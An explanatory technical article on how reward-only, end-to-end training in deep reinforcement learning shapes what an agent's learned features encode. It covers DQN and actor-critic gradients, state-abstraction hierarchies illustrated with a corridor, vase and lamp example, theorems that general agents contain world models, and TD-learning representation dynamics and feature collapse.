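# Reward-shaped state representations in end-to-end deep reinforcement learning

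## How does reward shape what an agent perceives?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns by training a neural network, which condenses raw data, such as the pixels of a camera image, into a list of numbers and computes an action from that list. Under end-to-end training, reward is the only training signal for the whole network, and nobody labels the objects in the image or their positions. Because training shapes the list only to earn more reward, the list may hold very little information about parts of the surroundings that have never affected reward.

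### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot stands in a short corridor with a charging dock at one end. The walls are red on some days and blue on others. The *state* is the full situation, including the robot's position, the colour of the walls, and anything else that could affect what happens next. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here a camera image, and it can contain less information than the state. At each step the agent picks an *action*, moving one step towards the dock or one step away. It receives a *reward* of 1 on reaching the dock, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step.

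The *return* adds up all future rewards, with a discount for delay:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the dock collects a return of 0.9 from two steps away and 0.81 from three. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and the *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Many agents learn *action values*, written $Q$, which are the expected returns for taking a particular action first. Two steps from the dock, the action value is 0.9 for walking towards it and 0.729 for stepping away and then walking back.

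None of these figures depends on the colour of the walls, so colour is not a reward-relevant feature, even though the walls may fill most of the camera image. Position is reward-relevant because it changes the expected reward.

### One network, one source of error

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the agent's network in two parts. An *encoder* turns the observation into a vector of features, called the *representation*. Smaller networks, usually called *heads*, then compute values or actions from that vector.

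The best-known early example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven Atari video games. Its input was the last four screens, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single screen often leaves the state of the game ambiguous. Two layers of image filters and a layer of 256 units made up the encoder. The head was a single linear layer with one output per action, each output being an estimate of $Q$. The training loss was

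$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a'; \theta^-) - Q(o, a; \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, $o$ for the observation, $a$ for the action taken, $r$ for the reward that followed and $o'$ for the next observation. The maximum runs over the possible next actions $a'$. The symbol $\theta^-$ marks an earlier copy of the weights, which stays fixed while $\theta$ changes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over steps drawn from a store of past play. The first two terms form a target: the reward just received, plus the discounted value the network predicts one step later. The loss is the squared gap between that target and the current prediction.

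The scale of the reward also affects which distinctions matter. Game scores vary widely, so the team set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training. They noted that the agent could then no longer distinguish rewards of different sizes. If a ten-point target and a hundred-point target both give a reward of 1, there is one less reason for the features to encode the marks that tell them apart on the screen.

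Actor-critic methods use two heads. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic predicts value. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the combined loss as a policy loss plus a weighted value loss, which for a single step comes to

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi(a \mid o; \theta)\,\hat{A} + c\,\big(R - V(o; \theta)\big)^2$$

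In this formula, $\pi(a \mid o; \theta)$ is the probability the actor gives to the action taken, and $V(o; \theta)$ is the critic's prediction. $R$ is the return observed over the next few steps plus an estimate of the value of what comes after. The advantage $\hat{A} = R - V(o; \theta)$ is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted, and it is held constant in the first term. The first term makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected, and the second trains the critic. The weight $c$ balances the two terms. Practical versions add a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which helps exploration.

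*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016) introduced A3C, a widely used actor-critic method. Its actor and critic typically shared every layer except the output layers. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) still uses this layout, with one shared image encoder and a single linear layer for each output.

### What reaches the encoder

Neural networks learn by gradient descent: the training procedure computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves the weights so as to reduce it. For the weights of the encoder, $\theta_{\text{enc}}$, the chain rule of calculus gives

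$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}} = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}\frac{\partial V}{\partial \phi} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \phi}\right)\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}}$$

where $\phi$ is the feature vector. Everything inside the brackets has come back through a head. For DQN the policy term drops out and $Q$ takes the place of $V$. There is no other route by which the loss can affect the encoder, so a property of the state can shape the features only if it makes a difference to the errors at the heads.

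Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, work this out for a linear value head, $V = \phi \cdot w$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. In their idealised model the features of a state $x$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d\phi(x)}{dt} = \alpha\,\delta(x)\,w$$

with $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\delta(x)$ the target minus the prediction. The error $\delta(x)$ is one number per state, and $w$ is the same for all states. At any given moment, then, the value loss pushes the features of every state along one common line, further for some states than for others. In the corridor the correct value two steps from the dock is 0.9 under red walls and under blue, and nothing in the loss rewards the encoder for telling the colours apart.

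This argument needs some care because the target includes the network's own predictions, which carry information about which states follow which. Lyle and Rowland prove that an agent that keeps a separate value for each state and learns from its own next-step predictions picks up some of the structure of the environment's transitions, even without reward. This structure appears in the path its values take towards zero. An agent that learns from complete observed returns does not pick up this structure. The result is less dependable when features and head learn together. Where reward is rare, the head's weights $w$ can shrink towards zero, and the features then stop changing because $w$ multiplies every update to them.

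Their model also lets the features of each state move independently. In a real encoder, all observations share the same weights, so a correction for one image also shifts the features of others, sometimes in directions that no error would produce directly. The chain rule therefore describes how reward pushes the features to change, but doesn't fully describe what they contain.

### When features came first

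Earlier researchers mostly chose an agent's features before it began learning from reward. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper behind the standard Atari test bed, compared several hand-designed sets. The simplest divided the screen into tiles and recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. Another set tried to detect objects and encode their positions and speeds; it did reasonably well on the games used for tuning and much worse on new ones. Reward determined only how much weight each feature received, so the tile features recorded a colour whether or not it had anything to do with the score.

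Features could also be learned without reward. Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They then learned a policy on those numbers. In their test, an agent had to navigate a small maze using noisy images, each of which the autoencoder compressed to two features. A classifier given those two features chose the wrong map square, out of 36, 19.9% of the time. Using the classifier's error to adjust the encoder as well reduced this rate to 0.54%. The classifier was trained on correct answers, which a reward signal does not supply, but the comparison shows why training the encoder on the task's own error is attractive.

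DQN used reward to learn its features. Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, unlike the autoencoder approach, their network "may learn features that are directly relevant to discriminating action-values". DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven Atari games they tested.

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) took Atari agents trained with A3C, destroyed the policy and value outputs, and retrained them with the rest of the network kept. The agents recovered far faster than they had first learned. Most of the original training time had evidently gone into learning the representation, which end-to-end training shapes only through the error that flows back from reward.

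The same paper proposes a compromise, in which the encoder is also trained on a *self-supervised auxiliary loss*. This is an extra training error computed from observations and actions, without reward, such as the error in guessing which action led from one observation to the next. In the corridor, a loss for reconstructing the camera image would push the encoder to register wall colour from the first day. Some recent agents go further and train the encoder on a separate objective. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a weighted sum of errors in predicting the reward, the next feature vector and the end of the episode.

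Designers can also block an error from reaching the encoder. A *stop-gradient* lets one part of a network use a value without letting that part's loss change the weights that produced it. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) places one between the policy's encoder and the critic, so the critic uses the policy's features but only the policy loss shapes the encoder.

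### A map of DQN's features

An early sign that reward-trained features follow value came in 2015, after DeepMind had extended DQN to 49 Atari games. Its researchers recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer, the end of the encoder, during play of Space Invaders. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tends to keep close neighbours close, and coloured each point by the value the network predicted.

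Screens that looked alike tended to be close together on the map, as they might with any image-processing network. Some screens that looked different were also close together when their predicted values were similar. For example, near the end of a level, when the orange bunkers matter little to the score, screens with different bunkers were close together. Screens from human play overlapped with screens from the agent's play, so the pattern did not depend entirely on how the agent played.

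This evidence is only suggestive. A two-dimensional map distorts distances. In a game that always runs the same way, situations of similar value often look similar too, so it is hard to separate the influence of value from that of appearance. Vectors that lie close together can also differ in some small, consistent way.

A *linear probe* tests for such differences directly. The researcher freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier to predict a given fact, such as the colour of the walls, from the features. If the classifier succeeds on observations it was not trained on, the representation encodes the fact in an easily readable form. Failure is harder to interpret, because the fact may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

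### Not required, or removed

An agent's *ontology* is the set of distinctions between situations that its representation can express. If the encoder gives the same vector to red and blue corridors that are otherwise alike, then wall colour is missing from the ontology, and no head can use it, however well trained. The encoder does not necessarily discard every property that reward ignores.

In a simple example, an encoder has two features and the robot is two steps from the dock. An untrained network usually gives different vectors to images that differ in colour, so the blue corridor starts at (0.5, 0.3) and the red one at (0.5, −0.3). The value head has weights (1, 0.5), held fixed for simplicity, and predicts 0.65 for blue and 0.35 for red. Both should be 0.9, so the errors are 0.25 and 0.55. Under Lyle and Rowland's rule, training moves each vector along the line (1, 0.5) until its error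 is gone, so blue ends at (0.7, 0.4) and red at (0.94, −0.08). Both predictions are now 0.9, so colour no longer affects them, but the two vectors remain far apart and a linear probe could still separate them.

If the representation has only one feature, the head multiplies that feature by a single weight, so states with equal values must have equal features. The representation no longer encodes colour, even though the reward, the task and the correct values have not changed.

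Whether reward requires a feature therefore depends on the task, and one can check by asking whether the feature changes expected reward or the best action. To find out whether training removes the feature from a particular network, one has to examine the features that network has learned. The robot's score doesn't show whether the feature was removed, because both encoders predict the same values and both robots reach the dock in two steps.

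## Which distinctions does an agent need in order to earn its reward?

Researchers usually work out which features a task requires by using a *state abstraction*, a rule that assigns each state $s$ to a class $\phi(s)$ and merges all states in the same class. An encoder merges two states when it gives them the same vector. The coarsest abstraction that still serves a given purpose keeps only the distinctions that purpose requires.

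### What merged states must share

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) identifies five types among the rules that earlier researchers had proposed for grouping states. Each type specifies what two states must have in common before $\phi$ may put them in the same class. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) sets out all five formally, and three matter most here.

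The *optimal-action abstraction* merges two states only if the best policy, $\pi^*$, takes the same action in both:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$$

The *action-value abstraction* merges them only if every action is worth the same in both, including the actions a good agent would never take. Here $Q^*$ is the action value for an agent that acts optimally after its first action:

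$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a) \;\text{ for all } a$$

The *model-irrelevance abstraction*, also known as bisimulation, merges them only if every action brings the same expected reward and leads to each class with the same probability:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{s' \in z} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in z} P(s' \mid s_2, a) \;\text{ for all } a, z$$

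$R$ is the expected immediate reward, $P$ gives the transition probabilities, and $z$ is any class. The sums run over all states in a class, so the two states may lead to different successors as long as $\phi$ merges those successors too.

The two remaining types lie between these. One merges states that share a best action and its value. The other merges states whose action values agree under every policy that treats merged states alike. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) develops a related idea, the MDP homomorphism, which also allows actions to swap roles between matched states.

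Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, add a stricter rule, the *observation-predictive abstraction*. Merged states must agree on expected reward and on the probability of every possible next observation $o'$:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \;\text{ and }\; P(o' \mid s_1, a) = P(o' \mid s_2, a) \;\text{ for all } a, o'$$

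The agent must also be able to compute its next representation from the current one, the action and the new observation. When a single observation does not reveal the state, the same definitions apply with the agent's whole history of observations and actions in place of $s$.

From strictest to most lenient, these rules are observation-predictive, model-irrelevance, action-value and optimal-action. An encoder that satisfies one of them also satisfies all the more lenient ones, but not necessarily the stricter ones. If two states have the same rewards and are followed by the same classes, adding up the rewards step by step gives them the same action values. States with the same action values also have the same best action.

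The four rules only restrict which states an encoder may merge, so an encoder that keeps every state separate satisfies all of them. The order therefore describes the least that features must contain for each purpose. Ni and colleagues observe that, if training reaches the optimum, training a value function end to end yields an action-value abstraction, and training a policy end to end yields an optimal-action abstraction. Neither kind of training pushes the encoder to meet the stricter rules.

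### A corridor with a vase and a lamp

Suppose a robot walks through cells 1 to 4 of a corridor to a goal just past cell 4. It earns 1 on arrival and loses 0.1 at every step. It can see a vase, which is either intact or broken, and a lamp, which is either on or off. Four cells, two vase conditions and two lamp settings make 16 non-terminal states. The action "go" moves the robot one cell forward. The action "go and mend" also moves it one cell forward and leaves the vase intact, but reduces the reward by a further 0.4 whether or not the vase was broken. Every run ends within four steps, so the rewards don't need discounting.

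From cell 4, "go" earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Working backwards gives 0.8 from cell 3, 0.7 from cell 2 and 0.6 from cell 1. "Go and mend" is worth 0.4 less in every cell, because a mended vase brings no reward later.

The best action is therefore "go" in all 16 states, so the optimal-action abstraction has one class. A policy could ignore the camera and still collect the maximum return. The action-value abstraction has four classes, one per cell, because the values differ only between cells.

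The model-irrelevance abstraction also has four abstract states. Cells 1, 2 and 3 give the same immediate reward, −0.1 for "go", but cell 3 leads to cell 4, where the reward differs, so the abstraction separates cell 3 from cells 1 and 2. It also separates cell 2 from cell 1, because only cell 2 leads to cell 3. It ignores the vase and the lamp because they never lead to a difference in reward.

Predicting observations requires all 16 classes, as long as the camera shows the vase and the lamp at the goal. A robot in cell 2 with a broken vase will see a broken vase in cell 3 if it chooses "go", so the features in cell 2 must record the damage. If the image at the goal showed neither object, the four states in cell 4 would all lead to the same picture, and only 13 classes would be needed.

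The model-irrelevance result is easy to underestimate. A robot with four classes can predict the reward of any sequence of actions without error, and it can predict its own next features just as well. Ni and colleagues prove that the one-step conditions guarantee this over any number of steps. Many people would call such a robot's predictor a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Yet the robot cannot tell a broken vase from an intact one. (Value-equivalent models, which need only give correct values, can leave out still more.)

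An encoder trained to predict its own next vector also produces the target of that prediction, so it could predict perfectly by giving every state the same vector. Only the requirement to predict reward as well rules this out, and it makes the encoder keep just the features that affect reward now or later.

Adding self-prediction to a value-trained encoder does not change this. Ni and colleagues show that if features support exact optimal action values and also predict the next features, then they determine the reward as well:

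$$R_z(z, a) = Q^*(z, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(z', a')\right]$$

Subtracting the best value in cell 3 (0.8) from the value of "go" in cell 2 (0.7) gives −0.1, the correct reward. The encoder now satisfies the model-irrelevance rule, and four classes are still enough.

The vase's condition does affect the return of some policies. A policy of mending only broken vases, for example, would earn 0.4 less when the vase started out broken. But the robot could follow that policy only if its features already separated broken vases from intact ones, and its reward gives it no incentive to follow it.

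### Small changes to the reward

The class counts depend on seemingly minor details of the reward. Suppose mending subtracts an extra 0.4 from the reward when the vase is broken but only 0.1 when it is intact. "Go" is still best in every state, but the value of "go and mend" now depends on whether the vase is broken, so the action-value and model-irrelevance abstractions both need eight classes.

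| Abstraction | Classes when mending has a fixed price | Classes when the price depends on the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-action | 1 | 1 |
| Action-value | 4 | 8 |
| Model-irrelevance | 4 | 8 |
| Observation-predictive | 16 | 16 |

The vase is now relevant to reward because of the penalty for an action that the best policy never takes. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, built a grid world with the same property. Each state had two grid coordinates, plus a colour and a counter. One action changed the colour, for a penalty that depended on the current colour, and another advanced the counter for a fixed penalty. Three abstractions all dropped the counter but differed in what else they kept. The action-value abstraction kept both coordinates and the colour, the abstraction that preserves the best action and its value kept only the coordinates, and the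 optimal-action abstraction kept one coordinate.

The action-value and model-irrelevance abstractions happen to have the same number of classes in both versions of the corridor. Suppose instead that some runs charge the robot a toll of 0.2 in cell 1, others charge it in cell 3, and the robot can see from the start which applies. In cell 1, "go" has a value of 0.4 either way, so the action-value abstraction can merge the two cases. The model-irrelevance abstraction must separate them because the immediate reward is −0.3 when the toll is in cell 1 and −0.1 when it is in cell 3.

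### When merging costs reward

An optimal-action abstraction can always express the best policy, but an agent may fail to find that policy if it plans or learns values on the merged states. For example, suppose that turning left at a junction carries a penalty of 0.2 and leads to cell 4, while turning right carries a penalty of 0.1 and leads to cell 1. Left is better, with a value of 0.7 against 0.5. The abstraction merges cells 1 and 4 because "go" is the best action in both. A planner that uses the merged states therefore treats both turnings as leading to the same place, and it chooses right because the penalty is smaller.

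Walsh and colleagues report this kind of failure for planning and for Q-learning, the action-value learning method that DQN builds on. In their grid world, planning with the one remaining coordinate produced a suboptimal policy. They add that methods that search directly for a policy may still succeed. With the action-value or model-irrelevance abstraction, planning and Q-learning both find an optimal policy.

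Features in a trained network rarely match exactly, so it also matters what an approximate merging costs. Abel gives a bound for merging states whose optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The best policy on the merged states loses at most

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in value, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.2. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. Still, it means that "required" comes in degrees: an agent can drop a distinction worth very little reward and remain close to optimal.

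### Agents with many goals

A second objective that favoured an intact vase would split the robot's classes further, and an agent with many objectives would need still more distinctions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalise this intuition in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and they show how to recover that model from the agent's choices.

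The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent observes the full state. The environment must also be *communicating*, which means some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The corridor is not communicating because the robot cannot turn back. It would be if the robot could also reverse, switch the lamp and knock over the vase, and if reaching the goal did not end the run.

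The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and picks an action deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which names states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent, with failure rate $\delta$, if its chance of achieving every goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance for that goal.

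Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.8, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.06. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 meets the same limit at depth 901. For a transition with probability 0.001, the first agent's error at depth 101 could reach 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An imperfect agent may therefore know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

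### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The recovery procedure resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose "go" sometimes slips, and an experimenter wants to know how often it succeeds from a certain state. The experimenter sets the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- take action $a$ first, then try "go" from that state ten times and succeed at most $k$ times;
- take action $b$ first, then try "go" from that state ten times and succeed more than $k$ times.

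The opening action has no effect on the trials, but it reveals which alternative the agent has chosen. The experimenter repeats the question with increasing $k$ until the agent switches from $b$ to $a$. If "go" succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of at most seven successes in ten trials is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62, so an optimal agent switches at $k = 8$. The experimenter then estimates the success rate by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of trials, which gives $7.5/10 = 0.75$. More trials make the estimate more precise but require a deeper goal, with a depth of $2N + 1$ for $N$ trials. A suboptimal agent may switch early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

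Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the full table of transition probabilities. The experimenter needs no access to the network's weights or features.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 10, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained. At depth 50, the error for the most trained agents was 0.034. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but it did not test whether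 agents without an explicit model develop one.

Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem proves the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem's goals refer to full states, and this matters for the robot's ontology. In the two-way corridor, some goals would involve a broken vase with the lamp on. An agent competent at all the goals would have to know how the vase and the lamp behave, even if no reward in its training had depended on either.

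### Chance and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, and it may receive observations that reveal only part of the state. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would carry no information. With $N$ trials, the new bound is

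$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)\,L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

In the earlier case, with probability 0.8, failure rate 0.1 and depth 101, which allows 50 trials, the limit rises from 0.06 to about 0.10.

For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. The option "at most seven successes in ten" covers 968 different sequences of successes and failures, but a choice between two sequences, such as a run of successes and a single failure, is enough. If "go" succeeds 80% of the time, an optimal agent prefers seven successes in a row (probability 0.21) to one failure (0.20), but prefers one failure to eight successes in a row (0.17).

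The result for hidden states holds even if every state produces the same observation, so that the agent can never detect which state it is in. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can act at random and will eventually make all the required attempts by chance. It only needs information about which alternative is more likely, and it can achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has done so. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long, or if goals referred to observations instead of hidden states. If all observations are identical, an agent can be optimal at goals about observations even if it has no information about the transitions.

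This limits what the theorem implies about perception. An agent's policy can contain accurate transition probabilities even if its features do not track the current state. Such an agent can have a world model with very little *grounding*, which here means how closely the representation follows the actual state of the environment.

### One goal, or one step

The recovery procedure changes the goal and checks whether the agent's choice changes, so it needs more than one goal. A single choice between "at most seven" and "more than seven" successes in ten would show only whether the probability is above or below about 0.74. The original corridor robot's choices reveal even less, because it chooses "go" in every state, however the vase and the lamp behave.

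Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. It is usually summarized as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, and nobody could learn anything about the environment from it.

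An agent with many goals still does not need to learn transition probabilities if each goal concerns only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no transition probability can be bounded from the policy of an optimal *myopic* agent, whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.2. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

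The theorem sets no minimum for what a DQN agent trained on one Atari game must learn about the game, because the agent, though not myopic, has a single, fixed objective. The action-value abstraction does require such an agent's features to distinguish any two situations in which some action has a different value.

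## Why would training erase information that reward does not need?

An agent like DQN does not need to distinguish between states when the difference changes no action's value, but an untrained network already makes many such distinctions by chance. Whether they remain depends on how training changes the weights. For a linear network, this can be worked out in a few lines of algebra.

### An input that does not affect value

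Suppose the encoder computes $\phi = Ax$, where $x$ is a list of inputs and $A$ is a matrix of weights. The column $A_j$ contains the weights that carry input $x_j$ into the features. The head predicts $V = w \cdot \phi$, with $w$ fixed, and the value loss is half the mean squared gap between $V$ and a target $y$. Training also applies *weight decay*, a common penalty that shrinks every weight at a rate $c$ in proportion to its size. To keep the algebra simple, the inputs are *whitened*: each has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. Gradient descent then changes the column at the rate

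$$\frac{dA_j}{dt} = -w\,\big(w \cdot A_j - \mathbb{E}[y\,x_j]\big) - c\,A_j$$

If $x_j$ is the colour of the corridor walls, it has no correlation with value, so $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j] = 0$ and

$$\frac{dA_j}{dt} = -w\,(w \cdot A_j) - c\,A_j$$

The product $w \cdot A_j$ is the effect of colour on the predicted value. That effect is pure error, and the value loss removes it. But the correction acts only along $w$, because any part of $A_j$ perpendicular to $w$ has no effect on the prediction.

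If $w = (1, 0)$ and $A_j$ starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$, then without weight decay the first component falls to about 0.003 after 5 time units, while the second stays at 0.5 indefinitely. With weight decay of $c = 0.01$, the second component also falls to about 0.003, after 500 time units. An input that predicts value keeps its weight along $w$ because the value loss counteracts the decay.

Because a weight of 0.003 is not zero, a linear probe could still read the colour from noiseless features by multiplying them by a large number. But noise of size 0.05 would be a tenth of the original signal and about fifteen times the remaining one.

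In a larger network, the value loss directly affects only a small share of the directions in feature space. The 2013 version of DQN had 256 features, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, with one output head for each. If the encoder were linear and the heads fixed, training would change the features along at most 18 directions and leave at least 238 unchanged.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers, which learn from labels instead of reward. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. They trained networks to classify objects by shape, texture or colour, using images in which the three properties were uncorrelated. Training generally made the target property easier to read and the other two harder, though still readable above chance. The networks were trained with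 weight decay, so the experiment does not separate the effect of weight decay from that of the classification loss.

Training also weakened some useful properties. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, either one was enough for the task. The networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training.

### Learning from the next prediction

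DQN learns partly from its own next-step predictions, a method called *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. Lyle and Rowland analysed the case of very many heads that share one representation, each with its own random, fixed weights. Together the heads cover every direction in feature space, so no part of the representation is at right angles to all of them. If all heads predict the return of the same policy and there is no reward, the features follow

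$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi$$

Here $\Phi$ is a table with one row of features per state, $P$ contains the transition probabilities under the policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

All features shrink under this equation, but at different speeds. Some patterns across states have the property that one step of the environment multiplies them, on average, by a number $\lambda$. These are the eigenvectors of $P$, and each fades at the rate $1 - \gamma\lambda$. Suppose that the corridor has walls that never change colour during a run, a door that opens or closes with probability 0.05 at each step, and a lamp that is on or off at random at each step. None of them affects reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the features that distinguish their conditions fade as follows:

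| Property | $\lambda$ | Fading rate | Left after 10 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall colour | 1 | 0.10 | 37% |
| Door | 0.9 | 0.19 | 15% |
| Lamp | 0 | 1.00 | 0.005% |

As the features shrink, the slowest-changing properties eventually make up most of what remains. In this sense, TD learning pulls features towards a few directions set by the transition matrix.

Adding a reward does not preserve the other distinctions between states. When Lyle and Rowland scaled the heads so that reward stayed in the equation, every feature ended up as a multiple of the value function, so the representation separated states only by their value. Many heads predicting the same return can therefore erase more information than a single head would.

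The result changes if each head predicts something different. A *cumulant* is any quantity that an agent adds up over time as if it were reward. Lyle and Rowland gave each head a randomly generated cumulant and proved that the features then settle at

$$\Phi_\infty = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} Z$$

where $Z$ is a table of random numbers. The features no longer collapse, because the random rewards give different returns to states that the real reward treats alike. Slow-changing properties still have an advantage. In the corridor, the factor $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ makes the door about five times as prominent as the lamp, and wall colour ten times.

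All these results depend on fixed heads. When Lyle and Rowland let the heads learn in a small grid world, a feature at first resembled a smooth pattern, but later resembled one that alternated sharply between states.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) considers the opposite extreme, in which the head adapts instantly to every change in the features. It proves that $\Phi^\top\Phi$ then stays constant. The head has already corrected any error that the current features can explain, so the remaining error can only rotate the features, without shrinking them or making them more alike. Rotation can still replace one distinction with another, so training preserves the number of independent features but can change what they represent.

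The heads in practical agents fall somewhere between fixed and instant. When Tang and Munos raised the learning rate of the heads in their Atari agents, performance usually got worse, because the faster heads left less error to train the encoder.

The features an agent learns also depend on how it learns its values. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied heads that predict how often the agent will visit each state. They showed that when the environment's transition matrix has only real eigenvalues, TD learning is unstable at any set of features other than the patterns with the largest $\lambda$. Learning from complete observed returns generally produces different features. In a cycle of three states, two features trained by TD kept rotating without settling.

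Random cumulants have had mixed success. Lyle and Rowland added them to a DQN variant and saw strong results on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but unstable learning on Seaquest. Tang and Munos found only a marginal gain over a well-tuned DQN across 15 Atari games. One possible reason for the difference is that frequent rewards already give the encoder plenty to learn from.

### When every target is zero

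In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores at random may play for a very long time without scoring. Until it scores, zero is the correct prediction for every state. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) applied the many-head equation to this case and concluded that the features of every state shrink to zero. This is an extreme form of *feature collapse*, in which a representation comes to distinguish few states or none.

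Many real networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every observation, the unit passes back no gradient and may never recover.

To look for collapse in trained agents, the team measured *feature rank*. They recorded the features of $n$ sampled states as the rows of a matrix $\Phi_n$ and counted the singular values above a threshold:

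$$\hat\rho = \left|\left\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Phi_n\right) : \sigma > \varepsilon\right\}\right|$$

Each singular value $\sigma$ gives the size of the features along one independent direction. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ excludes directions along which the features are nearly zero.

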